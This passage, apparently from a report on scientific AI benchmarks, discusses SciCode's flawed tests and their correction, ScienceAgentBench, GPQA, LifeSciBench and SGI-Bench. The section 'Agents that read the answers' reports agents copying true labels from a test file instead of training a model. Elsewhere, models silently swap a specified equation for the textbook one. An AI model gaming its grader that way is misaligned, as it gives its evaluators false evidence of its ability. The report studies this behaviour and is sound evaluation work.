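A model can build each step on the gold solutions to the earlier ones or on its own earlier code. The test is harder with its own code, because a mistake in the Hamiltonian makes the map wrong even if the loop in the third step is correct. Tian and colleagues chose the harder options for their standard set-up, giving the model no background text and making it build on its own code, because this is closest to how a scientist would use a model.

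SciCode also reports two scores. Subproblem accuracy is the share of single steps solved. Main-problem accuracy counts a problem only if every step passes, so even a modest failure rate on the steps means that few problems are solved. Of the ten models that Tian and colleagues tested in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the standard set-up, solving 26.0% of the subproblems but only 4.6% of the main problems, or 3 out of 65. GPT-4o solved 25.0% of the subproblems and just one main problem. With the background text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 35.4% of the subproblems and 12.3% of the main problems. A report could therefore have given this model's SciCode score as anything from about 5% to 35%.

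Later users have mostly reported results from the easier settings. Epoch AI notes that the SciCode scores it republishes from Artificial Analysis are subproblem scores. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory gives models the background text when it runs the benchmark. Its *About SciCode* says that this isn't the standard set-up but gives small models a better chance.

Scores on main problems were still very low in 2025. The best of the 33 entries on the HAL team's *SciCode* leaderboard at Princeton solved 9.2%. OpenAI's small o4-mini model reached that score in a simple harness for $1.74, while a run of Claude Opus 4.1 cost $625 and solved 7.7%. Oddly, the extra spending didn't improve the score, and an audit the following year found a likely reason.

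### Why scores stalled near 60%

By July 2026 subproblem scores had risen a long way and then clustered. *SCICODE-VERIFIED* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, where Claude Fable 5 had 60%, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 had 59%, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 56%, the same as its predecessor GPT-5.5. Either scientific coding became too hard for all of these models at about the same point, or something in the benchmark was limiting their scores.

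In August 2026, Hu and colleagues, most of them physicists, published an audit of all 65 test problems. For each problem, one expert ran the gold solution against its own tests, reworked the science and corrected the faults. A second expert then tried to refute each correction. The team dropped one problem, on focusing a laser beam, because it had no unique answer and no method could reproduce its gold solution. They found 262 defects in 63 of the remaining 64 problems.

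Of these, 192 could cause a correct solution to fail. They affected 54% of the subproblems but 91% of the main problems, because one wrongly failed step fails the whole problem. Only 8 defects made a test too lenient, and the other 62 were mostly untidy wording with no effect on the grade. These counts are approximate because the labels in the published log are sometimes inconsistent. For example, the 192 include a test on light absorption that a function could pass by always returning zero, which sounds more like leniency.

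Hu and colleagues judge that 150 of the 192 defects (78%) take specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics to notice. The most common kind of scientific defect was an unstated convention (77 cases). The problem left a choice open, but the test accepted only the one used in the gold solution.

### Correct answers marked wrong

A problem on QR factorisation shows how easily this happens. The factorisation expresses a matrix A as a product QR, where the columns of Q have length one and are at right angles to each other, and R has only zeros below its diagonal. Householder's method uses reflections to create these zeros one column at a time.

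For the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (4, 3), one reflection gives a Q with rows (−0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) and an R with rows (−5, −3) and (0, 1). The entry below the diagonal of R is zero, so a programmer can reasonably stop there. But the programmer could also apply the procedure to the last column, where only one number, x, is left to reflect. The formula then gives v = x + sign(x)|x| = 2x and multiplies x by 1 − 2v²/v², which is −1 for any x other than zero. The final 1 in R becomes −1, and the last column of Q also changes sign. These changes cancel, so both versions of Q and R multiply back to the same matrix.

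SciCode's gold solution to a QR factorisation problem applied the last reflection, but the problem statement did not include this step. In one test case, a program that stopped earlier failed because it returned 1.498 in the bottom corner of R, where the gold answer had −1.498. The correction adds an instruction to apply every reflection. A proofreader would have missed the fault, because seeing it requires knowing that a matrix has more than one valid QR factorisation.

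The Haldane problem in the test set had a similar fault. The model has two energy bands with opposite Chern numbers, and the problem did not specify which band to use. A solution that used a different band from the reference answer got every sign backwards and failed, though its physics was right.

The Ising problem had ten defects. Its simulation proposes flipping one spin at a time and accepts each flip with probability min(1, e^(−ΔE/kT)), where ΔE is the change in energy. A flip that lowers the energy therefore has an acceptance probability of 1. For one such flip, the gold answer was 54.6 (e⁴) because the reference code left out the cap at 1. This doesn't affect a simulation, where any number above 1 has the same effect as 1, but a model that returned the true probability failed the test.

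Other tests in the same problem depended on random numbers. The test for the critical temperature simulated a grid of 5 by 5 spins from a fixed random seed and compared the answer with a stored value. A correct program that drew its random numbers in a different order would get a slightly different answer and fail. Tian and colleagues had used this problem to illustrate domain tests. The corrected version checks whether the answer lies within 0.2 of 2.269, which is what a physicist would care about.

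One problem even penalised more accurate answers. The task was to compute the energy levels of a quantum oscillator, the lowest of which is exactly 1 in the problem's units. The reference answer was 1.0289 because the reference code took the first estimate from a coarse search. A program that refined the search and got closer to 1 failed.

Three rounds of review missed these errors partly because some appeared later, when pieces of text were lost in converting the problems into a dataset. In one problem, for instance, Planck's constant appeared as "times 10⁻³⁴", without the number in front. The reviewers had also been watching for tests that accepted wrong code, which are the rarer fault here. And models failed most steps in 2024 anyway, so a few undeserved failures would not have stood out.

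### Scores on the corrected benchmark

Hu and colleagues then ran twelve models on both versions with the same harness, background text and scoring. Accuracy rose from 45–60% to 84–98% on subproblems and from 9–27% to 69–92% on main problems. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, solving 98.3% of the subproblems and 92.2% of the main problems (59 of 64). The table gives main-problem scores for the five models they also ran without the background text.

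| Model | Original, with background | Corrected, with background | Corrected, without background |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.3% | 90.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.2% | 87.5% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.0% | 78.1% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 17.2% | 78.1% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 9.4% | 68.8% | 40.6% |

The original benchmark therefore badly understated the skill it was meant to measure. It also hid differences between models. GPT-5.5 solved two more main problems than DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview on the original version and eight more on the corrected one. ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro came first on the original main problems and sixth after the corrections. Small differences in rank mean little, though, because one problem is worth 1.6 points and most of the scores come from a single run.

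The low scores on the original version are also some evidence that the models hadn't memorised the answers. A model that remembered the gold solutions would have reproduced their odd conventions and passed the defective tests. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, Claude Mythos 5 passed dozens of tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered nearly impossible.

Hu and colleagues partly checked whether the corrections simply made the problems easier. They used the corrected tests to regrade code that models had written for the original version. GPT-5.5 went from 160 to 200 solved subproblems out of 287, and from 13 to 25 main problems. When it wrote new code from the corrected descriptions, it solved 273 subproblems and 58 main problems. Across four models, the better tests account for only 20% to 35% of the gain in subproblems, though Hu and colleagues consider this an underestimate because some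 functions' inputs or outputs changed during the corrections. The rest came from clearer descriptions and chance differences between attempts.

Hu and colleagues maintain that the science is as hard as before. That is clearly right where they restored a missing constant. It is less clear for a problem on how patterns form in a fluid. The original described the numerical scheme only in general terms, while the corrected version specifies the update formula, the grid spacing and even the number of bins in a histogram. A researcher would normally make these choices, but a grader that compares arrays of numbers works only if everyone makes the same ones. In other problems, such as the Ising model, Hu and colleagues loosened the test instead, so that any valid method passes. This leaves the choice with the model, but an expert has to work out for each problem which answers are equally good.

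All the reviewers belonged to the team that made the corrections, and nobody outside the team has checked the corrections blind. Still, each change is public, along with the reason for it, and many of the faults, like the Householder one, are easy to verify by hand.

The corrected version is nearly saturated when models get the background text, as GPT-5.6 Sol has only five problems left to solve. The original version still counted for 8% of Artificial Analysis's overall index of model ability in July 2026. By late November, Artificial Analysis's *AI Model Evaluations* listed it as a legacy benchmark under review, and the science part of the index is now based on two other tests.

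### What the background text does

Without the background text, the five models in the table scored 20 to 36 points lower on main problems and 10 to 22 points lower on subproblems. To find out why, Hu and colleagues examined 31 subproblems that at least two of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 solved with the text and failed without it. They found four causes of the failures they attribute to the models.

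One difficulty was rebuilding a long derivation. A problem on tiny particles held in place by laser light requires a Hamiltonian that combines each trap's stiffness with the forces between the particles. Without the text, the three models each produced a different Hamiltonian. Claude Opus 4.8 left out the trap stiffness, GPT-5.5 left out a shift in the particles' frequencies, and Gemini 3.5 Flash counted the stiffness twice.

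In other cases a model lacked a specialised fact. For example, when light bounces straight back off a material, its momentum changes by 2k, but the models used k. Sometimes they used the right method but made a small error implementing it, such as halving a time step twice.

The remaining cause is the most worrying for research. One problem concerns a substance that spreads out while a flow carries it along. The standard numerical method for solving the equations that describe this is SUPG, which suppresses false ripples in the answer. The problem stated a non-standard version of the equations, but all three models replaced it with the textbook version without saying so. The models already had the correct equations, and Hu and colleagues suggest that the background text helped by repeating them at the point where the model had to write the code.

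A scientist who has deliberately changed a standard method might not notice that the model had returned the standard one, since the code would run and give plausible numbers. But falling back on the standard method is sometimes useful. In the original version of this problem, the background text gave the points for a numerical integration as ±3/5, when the correct values are ±√(3/5). A model that used the textbook values instead would have had the right points. A good human collaborator would ask whether the departure from the textbook was intentional. A model can't usefully ask this in SciCode, because it returns only code and comments, and the tests ignore the comments.

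It's hard to tell how much of the drop each cause explains, because Hu and colleagues give no counts. Some of the drop may come from the benchmark rather than the models. According to the log, the background text gave unclear Householder instructions and left several other conventions unstated. If the corrections were also made in that text, a model tested without it doesn't receive them and can still fail for the same reasons. The scores without background therefore probably understate the models' ability somewhat.

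SciCode's background text helped all five models, but the scientific guidance in SWE-bench Science did not reliably help GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be because SciCode's background usually contains the formula that the next function has to compute. An agent given guidance about a bug still has to find the fault in a large program.

Even when the background text is left out, the scientists who wrote SciCode's problems have already done much of the planning for the model by dividing each problem into steps. The model receives these one at a time, each with its function header. Tian and colleagues nonetheless list breaking a complex problem into simpler ones among the skills that SciCode tests. On SWE-bench, an agent at least decides for itself which files to open and what to change first.

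A physicist working on the Haldane problem would have had to decide that the Haldane model was worth studying, that the Chern number was the right quantity to compute, and that a map over m/t₂ and φ would show something interesting. The physicist would also have compared the finished map with Haldane's published figure and, if the two differed, worked out whether the cause was a bug, a coarse grid or the choice of band. In SciCode, the tests make that comparison after the language model has finished, and the language model doesn't receive the result.

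## ScienceAgentBench: analysing a prepared dataset

In ScienceAgentBench, the agent receives a dataset and a short description of a goal, and writes the whole program without the ready-made steps that SciCode supplies. *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) draws 102 such tasks from 44 published papers in bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geographical information science, and psychology and cognitive neuroscience. In one task, the agent uses motion sensor data to work out when a person fell asleep and woke up. In another, it calculates the percentage of deforested land near roads in the Brazilian state of Rondônia.

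### From a published analysis to a task

Nine graduate students searched for peer-reviewed papers with public code and data. They picked self-contained analyses from these papers, prepared the data, and adapted the original code into gold programs. For each task, they wrote an instruction and a script to check the output. They began with 110 tasks and dropped four because the programs ran too long or were hard to set up.

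Nine subject experts, including professors and senior doctoral students, then reviewed the tasks. They judged whether each task was realistic and its gold program valid, corrected the wording, and wrote up to three hints per task. In response, Chen and colleagues revised 41 instructions and removed three tasks that were not typical of scientific work. Finally, the graduate students ran the gold programs for one another's tasks. They refined 29 tasks and discarded one whose result was hard to reproduce.

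The students left out code in R, Stata and Matlab because they did not know those languages well. Every program also had to finish within ten minutes, which excluded most work with very large datasets. The gold programs average 58.6 lines.

Some of the mapping tasks seem to come at least partly from tutorials. The paper's reference list includes several tutorials by the mapping-software company Esri, and some of their titles, such as "Predict deforestation in the Amazon rain forest", closely match benchmark tasks. Tutorial data are usually tidier than the data a researcher starts with.

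In terms of the five questions from the first section, ScienceAgentBench provides the problem, the data and the criteria for success. The agent divides up the work and submits only a program, so there is no written account to check. The experts' questionnaire compares the agent to a junior student completing an assignment, which fairly describes what the benchmark tests.

### The ClinTox task

ClinTox is a public dataset of drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved and drugs that failed clinical trials because they were toxic. The agent must train one model to predict both a drug's toxicity and its approval status, then save the predicted probabilities for the test drugs in a specified file. It also receives a list of the data files and a preview of their contents. The data give each drug's structure as a SMILES string, a line of text such as CCO for ethanol.

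In some runs the agent also gets a hint from an expert. In the hint for this task, the expert explains the dataset and recommends using the chemistry package DeepChem to represent each molecule by a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a long list of ones and zeros, each showing whether the molecule contains certain small groups of atoms.

The gold program follows this advice. It turns each molecule into a fingerprint of 1,024 numbers and trains a small neural network on the training drugs, giving extra weight to the rarer class. It then predicts both labels for the test drugs and saves the results. The agent may use a different method, as long as its predictions reach a ROC-AUC of 0.77 on the test set.

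ROC-AUC measures how well a model ranks cases. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of toxic drugs the model correctly flags against the share of harmless drugs it wrongly flags, as the cut-off for calling a drug toxic loosens. It also equals the probability that the model scores a random toxic drug above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

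Suppose a test set has three toxic drugs, which a model scores at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four harmless ones, which it scores at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The toxic drug has the higher score in nine of the twelve possible pairs of a toxic and a harmless drug, so the ROC-AUC is 9/12, or 0.75, and the model fails. If it had scored the third toxic drug at 0.5, it would have ranked ten pairs correctly, for a ROC-AUC of 0.83, and passed.

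ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, so dividing them all by ten would leave it unchanged. But a chemist who took the reduced probabilities at face value would badly underestimate the danger. ScienceAgentBench sets the measure and the pass mark, so the agent does not have to consider which errors would matter to a chemist.

### How the grader scores a program

Chen and colleagues report four measures. The valid execution rate is the share of programs that run without errors and save a file under the right name. The success rate is the share that also meet the task's own criterion, such as the 0.77 threshold for ClinTox. They also record the cost of the model's output and how closely each program resembles the gold program.

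The similarity score adds very little to the success rate. In 2024, Llama 3.1 70B, answering in one go, solved 5.9% of the tasks and scored 81.5 for similarity, while OpenAI's o1, in a better set-up, solved 42.2% and scored 88.4. But every successful program automatically scores 100 for similarity. Without the successes, both models average about 80, so the score apparently does little to distinguish one model's failed programs from the other's.

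When the output is a figure, such as a map of gaps in Toronto's fire-station coverage, GPT-4o compares it with the gold figure and scores it three times. The figure passes if its average score is at least 60.

A program can do almost everything right and still fail, so the benchmark also has rubrics that give partial credit. GPT-4o drafted them and the experts revised them. The ClinTox rubric has 80 points, 15 of them for setting up the neural network with the same layer size and learning rate as the gold program. A program that used another kind of model could lose those points even if it passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and used the rubrics only for a separate human evaluation.

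In that evaluation, two raters scored each of 102 programs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet without knowing which had passed. Successful and failed programs differed most clearly in how they loaded and processed the data, but not in how they formatted and saved the output. Many failures therefore began before any modelling, even though the benchmark supplies prepared data.

### Agents that read the answers

In early trials, some agents that were asked to train a model instead read the correct labels from the test file and reported them as predictions. The grader checked only the predictions, so on ClinTox this would give a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.

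Chen and colleagues responded by splitting the data again and keeping the true test labels for the grader. The agent's copy has dummy values such as −1 in their place.

Chen and colleagues took a second precaution against memorised code. Because the datasets are public, a model may reproduce a memorised program that downloads the original version instead of reading the files supplied. They therefore removed five random data points from each test set, so that such a program's results would no longer match the expected output. They skipped this step where it would have damaged the data, for example by leaving a hole in a map.

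This precaution caught a program written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The task was to learn from DAVIS, a dataset on how strongly drugs bind to proteins, and rank antiviral drugs by their predicted binding to a protein from the COVID-19 virus. The program tried to load DAVIS with a built-in function of the DeepPurpose package, but the function could not read the altered files correctly. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign of contamination. It may also reflect ordinary knowledge of the package, since a human user might well load the data that way. Relying on that function is a fault in either case, because a researcher's own data may differ from the public version.

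These precautions do not stop a model from remembering the method, because the gold programs are adaptations of public code.

### Results from 2024 and 2025

Chen and colleagues tested each model in three harnesses. In direct prompting, the model writes the program in one go. In self-debug, the harness runs the program and returns the result or error message, and the model revises its code. OpenHands CodeAct is a general-purpose agent with a command line, a code interpreter and a web browser. The table gives the success rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the five models in the main comparison.

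| Harness | No hints, best of three attempts | No hints, average attempt | With hints, best of three attempts | With hints, average attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 17.7% | 11.8% | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| OpenHands CodeAct | 21.6% | 14.1% | 24.5% | 15.7% |
| Self-debug | 32.4% | 22.9% | 34.3% | 27.8% |

The headline results were 32.4% without hints and 34.3% with them. Both count a task as solved if any of three attempts passed, but a scientist without the grading script would not know which attempt to keep. The averages across attempts, 22.9% and 27.8%, are closer to what a user would experience. Chen and colleagues left o1 out of the main comparison because it spends extra computation on reasoning. Without hints, o1 solved 42.2% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, but 27.1% on average.

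Self-debug outperformed OpenHands, the more elaborate agent. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and no hints, self-debug cost about 6 cents per task, compared with 96 cents for OpenHands. Claude had trouble with OpenHands' special file-editing command. In one case it kept duplicating parts of its program, and after several failed repairs it overwrote the file using ordinary Python. GPT-4o used the tools better and was the only model to do better in OpenHands than in self-debug, though only with hints.

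The hints usually raised the success rate, but they also made many programs less likely to run. In the drug-ranking task, for example, Claude worked without a hint by counting letters such as C, N and O in each drug's SMILES string, and trained a simple model that ran but ranked the drugs poorly. When a hint suggested neural networks suited to molecules and proteins, Claude wrote a program much closer to an expert's, but it failed because of the loading function.

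The *ScienceAgentBench* leaderboard run by Princeton's HAL team has results for twelve models, the newest from August 2025. OpenAI's o3 leads with 33.3%, followed by GPT-5 at 30.4% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 27.5%. These are single runs, so they are comparable to the averages in the table, not the headline results, and o3 solved just three more tasks than GPT-5. The choice of harness made a much larger difference. The team's paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), reports that o3 scored only 9.8% with a generalist agent that cost nearly three times as much to run as self-debug. All seven models that the team tried in both harnesses scored higher and cost less with self-debug.

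ScienceAgentBench appears to have no published results for models released in 2026. Wizwand's *Scientific Code Generation on ScienceAgentBench (test)* lists a method called LCP from March 2026, but it runs on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. LCP solves 27.5% of the tasks, the same as OpenHands with GPT-4o. The published scores are therefore out of date, and today's models would probably do much better, judging by their results on the corrected SciCode.

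### Twelve defects that reviewers missed

ScienceAgentBench contained errors even though it went through more human review than most benchmarks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked it with a tool called BenchGuard. For each task, BenchGuard gives a language model the instruction, the gold program, the grading script and a description of the software environment, and asks it to find contradictions between them. People then judge the findings. The paper reported 12 defects, and ScienceAgentBench's creators confirmed all of them. Seven were in the instructions, four in the gold programs and one in a grading script.

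The faulty grading script belongs to the drug-ranking task, which requires the agent to save the ranked drugs with one SMILES string per line. An agent could correctly write one of the drugs, foscarnet, as C(=O)(O)P(=O)(O)O, but the script searches the line for the word "Foscarnet" and marks the answer wrong because the word is missing. An agent that ignored the instruction and wrote the drugs' names could pass.

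Chen and colleagues print both of Claude's programs for this task. Both programs save SMILES strings, as instructed. Unless the grading script has changed since 2024, both would have failed even with a perfect ranking.

The reviewers could easily miss this fault because the experts' questionnaire covered the gold program, the instruction, the hints and the rubric, but not the grading script. The graduate students ran the gold program, but that would not have exposed the fault. The program copies its output from a ranking that DeepPurpose produces using the drugs' names, so it agrees with the grading script and both contradict the instruction. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who build a benchmark become fixed on their own solution and stop noticing the choices they made. Someone who wrote a new program from the instruction alone would probably have found the problem.

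Another defect made a task on heart recordings unsolvable as written. The instruction named a file called `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the gold program analysed `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`, so an agent that correctly analysed the named file would get the wrong answer.

The true number of defects may be higher than 12. Claude Opus 4.6, one of five models that Tu and colleagues tried in BenchGuard, found 10 of the 12 from the task materials alone. But BenchGuard had produced the list of 12, so, as Tu and colleagues note, this result can't be used to estimate how many defects BenchGuard missed. Only Claude Opus 4.6 found a defect that they describe as test data contamination in a gold program. The other four models missed it even when they could also see an agent's solution.

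Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, built a separate tool that also found 10 of the 12, using the same Claude model. With a newer Claude model, their tool flagged major problems in 25.7% of the tasks across 168 benchmarks. This figure relies on a model's judgement and may be too high. On ScienceAgentBench, only about half of the tool's 27 findings even partly matched a confirmed defect, though some of the others may be real defects that nobody has confirmed.

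### The case for testing tasks separately

Chen and colleagues built the benchmark partly in response to The AI Scientist, a 2024 system whose makers said it could carry out research from the first idea to the finished paper. They argue that an agent can fully automate data-driven discovery only if it can complete every essential task, such as processing data, building models and drawing figures, so anyone who claims full automation should first show that the agent can do these tasks. In the conference version of the paper, Chen and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to scientific discovery in general.

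ScienceAgentBench also objects to using a language model to review finished papers, the method used in The AI Scientist. A program can compare a ROC-AUC with 0.77 and get the same answer every time, while a model's opinion of a paper is much harder to verify. Separate tasks also make faults easier to locate. The raters could trace many of Claude's failures to loading and processing the data, which would be hard to do from a weak finished paper. GPT-4o does grade the benchmark's figures, but judging how closely one figure matches another is a much narrower task than judging whether a paper is good.

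Chen and colleagues argue that an agent must succeed at the individual tasks before it can automate research, but they do not claim that this success would be sufficient. They conclude from low scores that agents could not yet automate research. They also note that the benchmark tests only code writing, and that reading the literature, suggesting ideas and planning experiments need separate tests. An agent could pass all 102 tasks without choosing a question or deciding how to split a dataset.

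Low scores also need careful interpretation, because a failure counts against the agent only if the task was fair, the harness let the model show its ability, and a real project could not avoid the task. The harness was clearly a problem for o3, which solved three times as many tasks in self-debug as in the generalist agent. The drug-ranking task would be questionable even with a corrected grading script. The agent passes only if its top five drugs match the gold program's top five, but that list is one neural network's prediction, not a laboratory result. A researcher would be free to use another sound method, which could produce a different list.

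Even allowing for these problems, the agents of 2024 performed poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 35 of the 102 tasks with hints and three attempts. If each of the 12 confirmed defects had caused a correct solution to fail, its score would still have been only 46%. Chen and colleagues were right that such an agent could not be trusted to carry out a whole analysis alone. But their argument relies on agents failing the tasks, so it weakens as scores rise. An agent that solved 95% of the tasks would meet the condition they set, but we still would not know whether it could run a research project.

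## GPQA and LifeSciBench: answering questions about science

Exam questions test scientific ability more simply than programming tasks do, because the model only has to give an answer. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is one of the most widely used tests of this kind. David Rein and colleagues released it in November 2023.

### Writing and checking the questions

Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's 448 questions, each with four possible answers. In one question, the test-taker gets the lifetimes of two quantum states and must choose which of four energy gaps would be wide enough to tell the states apart. A state's energy is blurred by roughly ħ (the reduced Planck constant) divided by its lifetime. The shorter-lived state lasts a billionth of a second, so its blur is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only one of the four gaps is wider than that.

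Two groups of people then tried to answer the questions, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% not counting errors identified afterwards. Highly skilled people from outside the field got only 34%, although they could search the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. Random guessing would give 25%.

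GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 GPQA questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* explains that the expert validators answered these questions correctly, while at most one of three non-experts did. The experts' success suggests that the questions have clear answers, and the non-experts' failure suggests that those answers are hard to look up.

This selection makes the original human scores useless as a baseline for Diamond, since the expert validators got all its questions right by definition. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* quotes the 65% and 34% next to its Diamond results, but those figures are for the full set. A fair comparison requires testing new people. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs in 2024 and gives the expert baseline as 70%.

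### From 39% to 96%

GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025). A model could get that score by solving fewer than one question in five and guessing at random on the rest. In 2024 OpenAI's o1 became the first model to beat the recruited experts on Diamond. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable overall than a person with a PhD. By December 2025 GPT-5.2 had reached 92%.

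GPT-6 Astra now has the highest score that Artificial Analysis lists, 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers out of 198. Vals AI's leaderboard, last updated in September 2026, has 26 models between 90% and 95.5%, a spread of about ten questions. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash are tied at 93.43%, although Fable costs 13 times as much per token. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls it "clearly saturated".

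A perfect score on GPQA Diamond may not be possible. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six of 165 Diamond questions that weaker models mostly answered almost at random, while stronger models tended to agree on an answer that differs from the official one. The official answers may still be right, because GPQA's writers designed the other options to look plausible and strong models may share a misconception. But the best models now get about the same proportion of questions wrong, so the last few points are hard to interpret. Epoch AI warns that contamination could be inflating scores, so it may also account for some of the rise since 2023.

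### What a correct choice shows

A model that picks the right option on most of these questions can recall specialised knowledge and reason with it. The grader doesn't examine that reasoning, and Inspect Evals' *GPQA* documents a version in which the model's whole reply is a single letter.

Choosing an answer is also easier than producing one. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark with ten options per question, it scored 41%, compared with 10% for random guessing. GPQA was built with explicit measures against such shortcuts, so this problem is probably smaller there.

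The options can still help a model that has read the question. On the energy question, a model could misestimate the blur by a factor of ten in either direction and still choose the same option. Chandak and colleagues suggest withholding the options and having a model judge compare the free-form answer with the reference. They find that this leaves models more room to improve on benchmarks that are close to saturation. However, some questions do not work without options. The energy question would have no single answer, because any sufficiently wide gap would be correct.

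Removing the multiple-choice options wouldn't make the questions much more like research. One of the worked examples that Vals AI gives to models describes a chemist who leaves the laboratory complaining that some compounds are "on top of each other". The correct option is that the compounds have similar polarities, so chromatography, a method of separating substances, has failed to separate them. Answering this takes some familiarity with laboratory work, but the chemist has already run the separation and noticed the problem. The answer doesn't show whether the model would have noticed the overlap without being told.

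The energy question likewise states the two lifetimes as facts. In a laboratory, someone would have measured them, perhaps badly, and the instrument or the motion of the atoms might blur the energies far more than the formula predicts. A model gains nothing on GPQA by doubting the data. It may well check its answer before replying, but the score doesn't record whether it did. Diamond also leaves out any question that an expert validator got wrong, which removes many of the questions on which experts disagree, and much research is about such questions.

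OpenAI tried to make a test closer to research with FrontierScience, released in December 2025. One part has 100 Olympiad-style problems with short answers, and the other has 60 research problems, each graded on a ten-point rubric with seven points needed to pass. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the first part and 25% on the second, though the two percentages aren't strictly comparable because the grading differs. OpenAI also acknowledges that both parts use constrained problem statements and do not test whether a model can come up with a new hypothesis.

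### LifeSciBench

In 2026, OpenAI released LifeSciBench, a set of 750 tasks written by 173 scientists with PhDs and industry experience. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues argue that most biology benchmarks consist of narrow questions about knowledge, while real research is often ambiguous and takes several judgement calls. They consider LAB-Bench, an earlier suite of practical biology tasks, closer to what is needed, but think it still doesn't properly test whether a model can weigh imperfect evidence and justify a next step.

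The tasks fall into seven types, based on a survey of practising scientists:

- evidence handling
- analysis
- design and optimisation
- scientific reasoning
- validation and operations, such as troubleshooting
- translation, which connects laboratory findings to patients
- scientific communication

In one analysis task, the model receives gene-activity measurements from many spots on a slice of a cervical tumour. It must sort the spots into four groups, identify the main cell type in each, and recommend one or two targeted therapies for the patient. One candidate target, a protein called F3, appears in 90–100% of the tumour spots but also in 80–90% of the others, so a drug aimed at it could hit a lot of other tissue. The rubric gives more credit for recommending drugs against two other proteins. It also awards three points for a warning the request doesn't ask for, that drugs that work by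 releasing the immune system may do little for this patient because none of the four groups consists of immune cells.

This task is much closer to a research decision than a GPQA question is. The scientist who wrote it chose the question, the data and even the number of groups, but the model has to interpret the result and say what to do about it. The rubric has a flaw similar to the overly wide tests in SWE-bench Verified. The model is asked for one or two therapies but earns points for naming each of five possible targets, so it could lose points by doing only what it was asked.

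Each model may search the web but can't ask for clarification, and it gives one written answer. An automated grader checks the answer against the rubric, which has 25 criteria on average, and the answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the points. Liu and colleagues also had experts score a sample of the answers to check the grader.

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised model for the life sciences, did best of the five models tested in mid-2026. It earned 57.6% of the points on average but passed only 36.1% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 25.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.6%, GPT-5.4 20.7% and Grok 4.3 13.0%. There were 171 tasks that no model passed. Newer models would probably do better. OpenAI also built the benchmark, as the paper discloses.

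GPT-Rosalind did best at communication and translation, earning about 71% of the points on each. It passed 28.1% of the tasks that came with files or links, compared with 45.1% of the text-only tasks. The difference often appeared when a model had to extract information from a large file or a complicated figure and then base a decision on it. Tasks with files may also be harder in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

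Many failed answers were partly right. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half of the points on average but passed less than 20% of the time. Some of these answers might still help a scientist who could spot what was missing. Liu and colleagues present the scores as evidence about single tasks, not as an estimate of how much a model would contribute to a research programme.

### Plausible steps and wrong answers in SGI-Bench

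SGI-Bench, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, lets researchers compare a model's reasoning with its final answers. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) describes its five families of tasks, which correspond to stages of research. The table gives the best score by any language model in late 2025.

| Task family | Tasks | What the model does | Best score |
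|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | 318 | Combines published evidence to reach a short answer | 18.48% exactly right |
| Idea generation | 315 | Proposes a method for a given problem | 55.40 out of 100 |
| Dry experiments | 271 | Fills in missing functions in a scientific program | 36.64% pass all five tests |
| Wet experiments | 68 | Plans a laboratory procedure from a fixed list of actions | 37.92 out of 100 |
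| Experimental reasoning | 291 | Answers a multiple-choice question about several images | 41.92% right |

Despite the word "workflows" in the title, these are separate tasks. A model doesn't test its own idea or interpret its own experiment.

On the deep research tasks, a model judge also compared each step of the reasoning with a reference solution. Several systems got more than half of their steps right, and the best got about 65%, but correct final answers were rare. Errors compounding across steps could explain this gap. If each step has a 65% chance of being right, independently of the others, all four steps in a four-step chain will be right only about 18% of the time.

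The benchmark's question selection probably widened the gap. Its makers tried each question on six strong models and removed any that more than half answered correctly. This lowers scores by design and favours questions on which models reason well for a while and then go wrong. The gap is therefore real for these questions but may be smaller in ordinary scientific work.

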